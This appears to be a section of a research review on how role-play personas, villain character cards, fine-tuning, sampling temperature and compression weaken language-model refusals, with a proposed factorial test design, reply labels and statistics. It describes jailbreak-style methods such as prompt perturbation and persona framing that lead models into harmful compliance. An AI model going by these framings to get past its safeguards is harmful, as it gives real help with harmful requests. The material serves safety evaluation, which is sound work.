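Altering the text of a request also changes p. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly inserted, deleted or replaced characters to make 25 versions of each prompt, and generated one reply to each. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), the success rate of harmful requests rose by up to 11 to 21 percentage points in models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. Setting the temperature to zero therefore offers limited protection against a user who keeps altering the prompt.

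The judge's errors compound in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as harmful and its errors are independent, it has a 22% chance of flagging at least one of 25 refusals. Vega and colleagues therefore counted a prompt as a success only when the share of flagged replies exceeded a threshold, which they set using human labels.

### A persona and a high temperature together

None of these studies measured the combined effect of temperature and persona. Howard and colleagues used no personas. Xie and colleagues tested requests phrased as role-play, but not across a range of temperatures. They found that role-play wording raised the share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B fulfilled from 67% to 97%, while Llama-3-8B's share fell from 22% to 18%.

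The two-token case suggests that role-play and a higher temperature together can lower the chance of refusal by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the refusing opening leads by 8 logits when the model acts as a plain assistant, and a mild character card reduces that lead to 3. At temperature 1, the card lowers the chance of refusal from 99.97% to 95.3%, a drop of 4.7 percentage points. Raising the temperature to 2 without the card lowers it to 98.2%, a drop of 1.8 points. Doing both lowers it to 81.8%, a drop of 18.2 points.

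A stronger card could reverse the effect of temperature. If it puts the opening that answers 3 logits ahead of the one that refuses, the model refuses 4.7% of the time at temperature 1 and 18.2% at temperature 2. The framings Chowdhury and colleagues tested cut refusals to about 10% or less, so they may have put many requests in this position. For those requests, a player who lowered the temperature to make the model safer might get slightly fewer refusals.

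## How to test which cause is at work

Changing the model, the character card and the sampling settings together shows only their combined effect. To separate the causes, a test has to change each one while the others stay fixed. It also has to cover the combinations, because a persona may weaken refusals more in one model than in another. Statisticians call this a factorial design.

### Eighteen conditions

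A manageable version compares two models, a developer's chat model and a role-play version trained from it. Each model runs with no persona, with a benign character and with a villain. Each of those runs uses greedy decoding, the developer's default settings and a typical role-play preset in turn. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 conditions. With 400 requests and five replies to each request, the test produces

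18 × 400 × 5 = 36,000 replies.

Comparing the benign character with no persona shows the effect of playing a character, and comparing the villain with the benign character shows what the character's morals add. The second comparison works only if both character cards have the same length, scene and format instructions, because Chowdhury and colleagues found that these parts reinforce each other. The wording of the request should also stay the same. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) ensures this with a template that has separate slots for the persona and the question.

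Greedy decoding gives essentially the same reply every time, so the six greedy conditions need only one reply per request. This saves 9,600 replies, enough to test twelve more characters on both models with greedy decoding. Adding characters would be useful because a result from a single villain could be due either to villainy or to other details on that character's card.

The role-play version also needs a control, a third model trained on the same prompts with plain answers. Without it, the test can't separate the effect of character dialogue from that of fine-tuning in general. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues couldn't separate them either. The control raises the total to 27 conditions and 54,000 replies. A downloaded community version is a poor substitute for a model trained for the test, because its maker may also have merged it with another model.

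In an illustrative example from *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), the original model refuses a harmful question asked directly, while a version trained on an evil character answers the same question inside a framing that suits the character. Both the training and the framing differ, so the example can't show which change mattered. The study's main comparison avoids this problem by giving every model the same prompts.

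Half of the 400 requests should be harmful and half harmless, in matched pairs like the two about a flatmate's messages. The requests should also cover many topics evenly. Xie and colleagues found that ten earlier test sets had over three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm, so their own set has ten requests on each of 44 topics. They also point out that AdvBench phrases every request as a command. Role-players often ask questions within a scene, so the test should include some of those too.

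### Adding size, compression and long conversations

To test size, the experimenter can repeat the comparison with models of several sizes from one generation of one family, using the same role-play data and numerical precision for each. The full design would take 108,000 replies for three sizes. A smaller version keeps only the no-persona and villain conditions, at the default settings, and needs 8,000 replies for each additional size.

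Compression needs a comparison of the same model at 16 bits and 4 bits, with nothing else changed, which Pal's study lacked.

*Persistent Personas?* offers a way to test the effect of long conversations. It combined persona dialogues of over 100 rounds with standard test questions on seven models. The kind of conversation mattered as well as its length. When models were too cautious with harmless questions, they mostly refused outright in conversations about the persona, but in conversations about a task they often gave explanations instead, much as models without a persona did. Mistaken refusals increased especially for questions about public or fictional people, who often appear in fan fiction.

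A similar test could ask the same questions after 1, 20 and 100 rounds, and compare the answers with those from equally long conversations without a persona. If both models receive the same transcript, any difference comes from how they respond to it. Letting each model write its own earlier replies is closer to what a player experiences, but a difference may then come from something one model wrote fifty turns earlier.

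### Five labels for a reply

Each reply should get one of five labels:

- A **refusal** declines the request in the assistant's voice.
- An **in-character refusal** declines it in the character's voice.
- A **safe answer** responds without giving real help with anything harmful.
- **Harmful compliance** gives such help, whatever the voice and however many disclaimers come with it.
- An **incoherent reply** is too garbled to be any of these.

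The judge should look for real help first. If there is none, it should check whether the reply makes sense, then whether it declines, and finally whose voice it declines in. This order gives each reply exactly one label.

Xie and colleagues also count a reply that apologises and then helps as compliance. But their only other label is refusal, so it includes replies that agree enthusiastically and then give no usable help. That is fine for measuring harm, but it would hide most of what happens in role-play.

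The request to the villainous pirate captain about the flatmate's messages shows how simpler measures go wrong:

| Reply | Correct label | Search for refusal phrases | One harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refused | Safe |
| The captain scorns people who read other people's letters | In-character refusal | Not refused | Safe |
| The captain gloats about his spies but gives no usable help | Safe answer | Not refused | Safe or unsafe, depending on the instructions |
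| The captain explains how to get into the account | Harmful compliance | Not refused | Unsafe |
| "I'm sorry, I can't", followed by working instructions | Harmful compliance | Refused | Unsafe |
| The same oath forty times | Incoherent reply | Not refused | Usually safe |

If "not refused" is taken to mean that the model complied, the phrase search misclassifies three of the six replies. It also misses compliance that follows an apology. A harm score does better, but it can't distinguish a refusal from a harmless speech or nonsense.

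Characters also decline for reasons unrelated to safety. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for questions that conflict with what a character should know. For example, a model playing a captain from 1720 stays in character when it asks "What's a phone?" The matched harmless request helps identify these cases. If the captain also can't explain how to share messages with a willing flatmate, his failure to help with spying is weak evidence about the model's safety.

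### What the judge is told to count

The instructions given to an automated judge can change the result as much as the choice of judge. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes a policy, for conversations in which a user tries to provoke harmful replies, that counts "playing along with harmful scenarios" as unsafe. That rule is reasonable for an assistant, but it would classify the captain's gloating and most other villains' lines as unsafe.

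*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to count incoherent and repetitive answers as safe. Under that rule, a model that starts giving such answers at a high temperature would appear safer.

The rules in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suit in-character text better. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 by how much practical help it gives with the harmful goal, and mentioning the harmful topic in a refusal earns no points. Under one rule, the judge considers whether a user who followed the reply would end up doing the harmful act or its opposite. The captain's gloating should score near 0, but so should a refusal or a string of nonsense, so the scores still need labels to tell these replies apart.

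*Disentangling Intent from Role* gets closer to the five labels by having the judge decide separately whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses and whether the reply is harmful. A reply that neither refuses nor is harmful is then a safe answer, unless it is incoherent. Incoherent replies are not rare, as Zhong and Li's experiment on Llama showed. To produce all five labels, the judge would also have to decide whether the reply is coherent and whose voice a refusal uses.

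### How far to trust the judge

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared how several automated judges and people labelled 200 replies from 20 models. The two human annotators agreed on 195 of them. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts correlated with the human counts at about 0.98, and a phrase search's at 0.75. Some smaller judges' counts had a lower correlation than the phrase search's. The phrase search tended to overcount refusals because it flagged stock disclaimers in helpful answers. Small judges often missed indirect refusals, which is a concern for role-play because indirect refusals are common there.

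Even the 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares the number of refusals per model rather than individual labels, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The replies also came from just ten prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas found that harmful compliance is harder to judge than refusal. Their two judges put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance on one test set at 0.11% and 1.12%, and disagreed mostly about replies with partial disclaimers or indirect help. People also disagree about harm. In the persona study *Persona Non Grata*, three annotators labelled 100 replies with a kappa of 0.71.

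A small judge model can be enough. Xie and colleagues trained judges with 7 billion parameters on human labels, and these agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as much larger models did. *When Safety Speaks a Language* instead used a majority vote of three open-weight judges, which matched human labels about 94% of the time. Neither figure comes from in-character text, so either method would still need to be checked on such text.

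A model should not judge its own replies. By default, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* used each tested model as its own judge, but Agnihotri and colleagues found that models often misclassify their own replies. Two models classed nearly all their replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 classed as non-refusals. In the factorial test, self-judging would also change the judge whenever the model changed, so the training could appear to change refusals when it had changed only the judging.

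A judge's errors are most misleading when their rate differs between conditions. Suppose 5% of replies give harmful help both with and without a villain card. The judge catches all of these, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other replies without the card and 10% of the other replies with it. Measured harmful compliance will then be about 6% without the card and 14.5% with it, even though the true rate is the same.

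People should therefore check some replies from every condition. Checking 50 from each of the 18 conditions means reading 900 replies. If the judge is right on 45 of 50, its true accuracy in that condition could be from about 79% to 96%. Pooling the three sampling settings gives 150 replies for each pairing of model and persona, which would narrow the range to about 84% to 94% if the judge were again right on 90% of them.

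A random sample will contain few harmful replies where they are rare, so the annotators should also check replies that the judge flagged. They shouldn't know which model or settings produced a reply. They will see the persona because it is in the text, but the experimenter can run the judge with and without the villain's character card to see whether the card changes its labels.

### Benchmarks for role-playing models

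The largest test of role-play products covers 16 platforms on which people chat with characters made by other users. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) selected 100 popular and 100 random characters on each platform. Each character answered 50 questions, so each group of 100 covered all 5,000 questions. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The rate ranged from about 39% to 80% across the platforms and was below 25% for every general-purpose model.

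This is strong evidence that the products are less safe, but it doesn't show why. Many platforms run their own fine-tuned models with hidden prompts and settings, so the gap mixes the effects of nearly all the causes in the factorial design. Wei and colleagues also asked each character every question twice in a row and judged the two answers together, so their figures are not rates for single replies.

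Their results also show that counting refusals isn't enough. On every platform, refusals made up at most 28% of the safe answers. In the rest, the characters responded harmlessly without refusing. Characters on the same platform also differed in safety by more than chance would explain, and the popular ones were less safe than the random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms (significantly so on eight). A test that uses only cards written by researchers could therefore miss the characters people talk to most.

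*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence on personas in the prompt. The researchers tested 25 personality profiles on four open-weight models with about 380 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies 3.3% of the time without a persona, and 17.3% of the time on average when the system prompt included a persona description of about 50 words. The other three models averaged between 25.2% and 31.6% with a persona.

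Adding five harmless in-character sample exchanges lowered Gemma-3-27B's rate from 31.6% to 2.8%, but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's only from 25.2% to 22.5%. Character cards often include sample dialogue, so the benign and villain cards should contain equal amounts of it. Otherwise, a difference caused by the sample dialogue may look like an effect of the character's morals.

Prompted personas ranked in much the same order of danger in every model, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. But this order did not hold when the researchers imposed the personas by changing the models' activations. In Llama, a conscientious and agreeable persona produced 3.8% unsafe replies when prompted and 81.8% when imposed through activations. Changing activations is different from fine-tuning, but the result suggests that a character who is safe in a prompt may not be safe when trained into the model.

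Other benchmarks measure how well a model plays its part, which matters because a model can seem safe when it is barely playing the villain. Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* that models that follow a persona more closely are commonly easier to jailbreak, especially when the persona is risky. *Too Good to be Bad* grades characters on a four-level moral scale and scores how convincingly models portray them. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but only tenth in general chat, so a general ranking can't replace a direct measure of role-play.

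*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) compares seven safety measures with nine measures of role-playing skill and finds a trade-off linked to villain characters. But its safety questions are multiple-choice, so they test whether a model can pick the safe option, not what it writes in a scene. *RoleCDE*, by Lai, Song and colleagues, presents dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with the model's safety rules. These could show whether a model follows the character or the rules, but making a character's choice in a dilemma is different from giving usable help with a harmful request.

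Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a general safety index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The index includes a test with adversarial prompts and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters, as role-players do. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and it gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. The two separate rates are more useful than the combined score for finding causes, because a persona could change both rates and leave the score the same.

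### The missing paper from April 2026

gentic.news' *Paper* (2026), an AI-generated news item dated April 4, 2026, reported that models which pass standard safety tests produce harmful content when told to play an unethical character. The item does not give the paper's title or name its authors or the models tested, and it says the researchers had not yet released the full paper.

No primary paper has been confidently matched to the news item. *Persona Non Grata* is the closest candidate from that month, but it appeared after the news item and mostly compares ways of giving a model a personality profile. The news item instead describes role-play prompts, such as one that casts the model as a scammer without ethics. Without a source paper, the news item adds no independent evidence. Its general claim is still plausible because Chowdhury and colleagues found the same thing in experiments with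 named models and published numbers.

### Do plain tests still rank models correctly?

A plain test can rank models correctly even when its refusal rates are misleading. Pal found a rank correlation of 0.96 between plain and framed attack success across twelve models. Much of that agreement comes from the wide range of models, since almost any test would separate a good 70B model from a weak 1B one.

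The ranking is less reliable among similar models. On plain requests, Qwen2.5-0.5B did better than Llama-3.2-1B, which did slightly better than Gemma-2-2B. The order reversed inside the framings. The gaps are small enough that chance could explain some of the reversal, but the plain test would still be little help in choosing between three small models.

Plain tests can also underestimate how much role-play training weakens refusals under a persona. In Llama-3-8B, that training lowered refusals of a persona jailbreak about twice as much as refusals of plain requests, so a plain test would have shown that the model refused less but missed about half of the drop under a persona. Plain tests can rule out models that already fail without a character, but models that pass still need to be tested with one.

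### When two causes interact

Suppose a villain card has these effects on refusals of harmful requests. The numbers are invented.

| Model | No persona | Villain | Drop in percentage points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 98% | 90% | 8 | 1.69 |
| Role-play version | 76% | 50% | 26 | 1.15 |

In percentage points, the card does over three times as much damage in the role-play version. In log-odds, it has a larger effect in the original:

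Original: ln(0.98/0.02) − ln(0.90/0.10) = 3.89 − 2.20 = 1.69,

Role-play version: ln(0.76/0.24) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 1.15 − 0 = 1.15.

Both calculations are correct. As in the comparison of small and large models, percentage points show how many more harmful requests get past each model, while log-odds show whether training made the model more sensitive to personas. In this example, training didn't increase that sensitivity. If the card had shifted both models equally in log-odds, the role-play version's refusal rate would have fallen to 37%, but it fell only to 50%.

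The example also shows why there may be no single answer to how much of the drop is due to the persona. The original model without a card refuses 98% of requests, and the role-play version with the card refuses 50%, a drop of 48 points. The card accounts for 8 of those points if it is added before the training and 26 if it is added after. The training accounts for the remaining 40 or 22. A report should give all four refusal rates so that readers can calculate the split in either order.

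Log-odds are very sensitive to small errors when refusal rates are near 100%. If the original model's true refusal rate without a card were 97% instead of 98%, the drop in log-odds would be 1.28 instead of 1.69. If it were 99%, the drop would be 2.40. Judge errors of that size are common, and they could have affected Pal's comparison of small and large models.

Averaging over different requests can also make a shift look too small. Suppose the role-play version refuses half of the requests 99% of the time and the other half 53% of the time, for an average of 76%. If the card lowers the log-odds of every request by 1.69, the rates fall to about 95% and 17%, and the average to 56%. The log-odds of the average have then fallen by only 0.91. To avoid this, the analysis can give each request i its own starting point:

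log-odds of refusal = aᵢ + b·T + c·V + d·T·V.

Here T is 1 for the role-play version and 0 for the original, and V is 1 when the villain card is present and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the effect of role-play training when no card is present, c is the effect of the card on the original model, and d is how much the card's effect changes after training. If all requests were equally easy to refuse, the example would give a = 3.89, b = −2.74, c = −1.69 and d = 0.54. A positive d means the card lowers the log-odds less in the role-play version. The full design adds similar terms for the benign character and the sampling settings.

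### Intervals and paired comparisons

With one reply to each of 200 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for the original model's refusal rate in the example would be 95.0% to 99.2% without the card and 85.1% to 93.4% with it. For the role-play version, the interval would be 69.6% to 81.4% without the card and 43.1% to 56.9% with it.

The interaction is less certain than any of the four rates because it combines the errors in all of them. The card's effect is 18 percentage points larger in the role-play version, with an interval of about 8 to 28, which clearly answers the practical question. In log-odds, d is 0.54, but its interval of about −0.6 to 1.7 includes zero, so these 800 replies can't establish whether one model is more sensitive to the card than the other.

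These intervals don't account for every condition using the same requests. Comparing each request with itself across conditions is usually more precise, because it removes variation between easy and hard requests. Suppose the card causes the role-play version to stop refusing 57 of the 200 requests and start refusing 5 others. The net loss is 52 refusals, or 26 percentage points. The paired interval runs from about 19 to 33 points, while treating the two sets of replies as unrelated would give about 17 to 35.

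More replies to the same request help less than more requests. For m requests with k replies each, the number of independent replies that would carry the same information is roughly

mk / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between replies to the same request. If r is 0.8, five replies to each of 200 requests are worth only about 238 independent ones. Correlations may well be this high, since sampling produces most non-refusals on a minority of requests. The extra replies are still useful for finding out how often a player who regenerates would get past a refusal.

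Repeating a run at temperature zero adds almost no new information. Li and colleagues ran the prompted conditions of *Persona Non Grata* three times at that setting and counted each run separately. A confidence interval that treats such runs as independent will be too narrow.

A bootstrap accounts for both the pairing and the repeats. It draws many random samples from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* used 1,000 such samples with 400 judged replies. In the factorial test, each draw should take a request together with all its replies in every condition. The experimenter should also choose the main comparisons in advance, because among 18 conditions some differences will look large by chance.

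### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see what else might explain the result:

- the exact version and numerical precision of each model, and the model and data that any fine-tuned version came from
- the chat template, the full system prompt and the character cards
- the temperature, the truncation rules and their order, any repetition penalty, the maximum length of a reply and the number of replies per request
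- the judge's exact version and instructions, and its error rate on human-checked replies for each model and persona
- the number of replies with each of the five labels, separately for harmful and harmless requests, with confidence intervals

A low limit on reply length is easy to overlook and could hide help that comes after a long in-character introduction. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, for example, stopped replies at 256 tokens. Pal recommends reporting raw counts, and notes that the study's own intervals for unclear replies don't all match the planned 400 replies per model. For models on online services, Pal also recommends repeating each run at least three times and recording the dates, because providers change or withdraw models.

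The table shows which result would support each cause. Each comparison keeps everything else the same.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Playing any character | Benign character and no persona, in the original model | More harmful compliance with the benign character |
| The character's morals | Villain and benign character | More harmful compliance with the villain |
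| Fine-tuning in general | Plain-answer control and original model, without a persona | More harmful compliance in the control |
| Training on character dialogue | Role-play version and plain-answer control, without a persona | More harmful compliance in the role-play version |
| Small size | Several sizes from one generation of a family | More harmful compliance in the smaller models, with and without a card |
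| Model family | Chat models of similar size from different developers, without a persona | Clear differences before any role-play begins |
| Sampling settings | Role-play preset and greedy decoding | More harmful compliance with the preset, beyond any rise in incoherent replies |
| Compression | The same model at 4 bits and 16 bits | More harmful compliance at 4 bits |
| A change of voice only | Any character and no persona | Fewer assistant refusals, about as many more in-character refusals, and no rise in harmful compliance |
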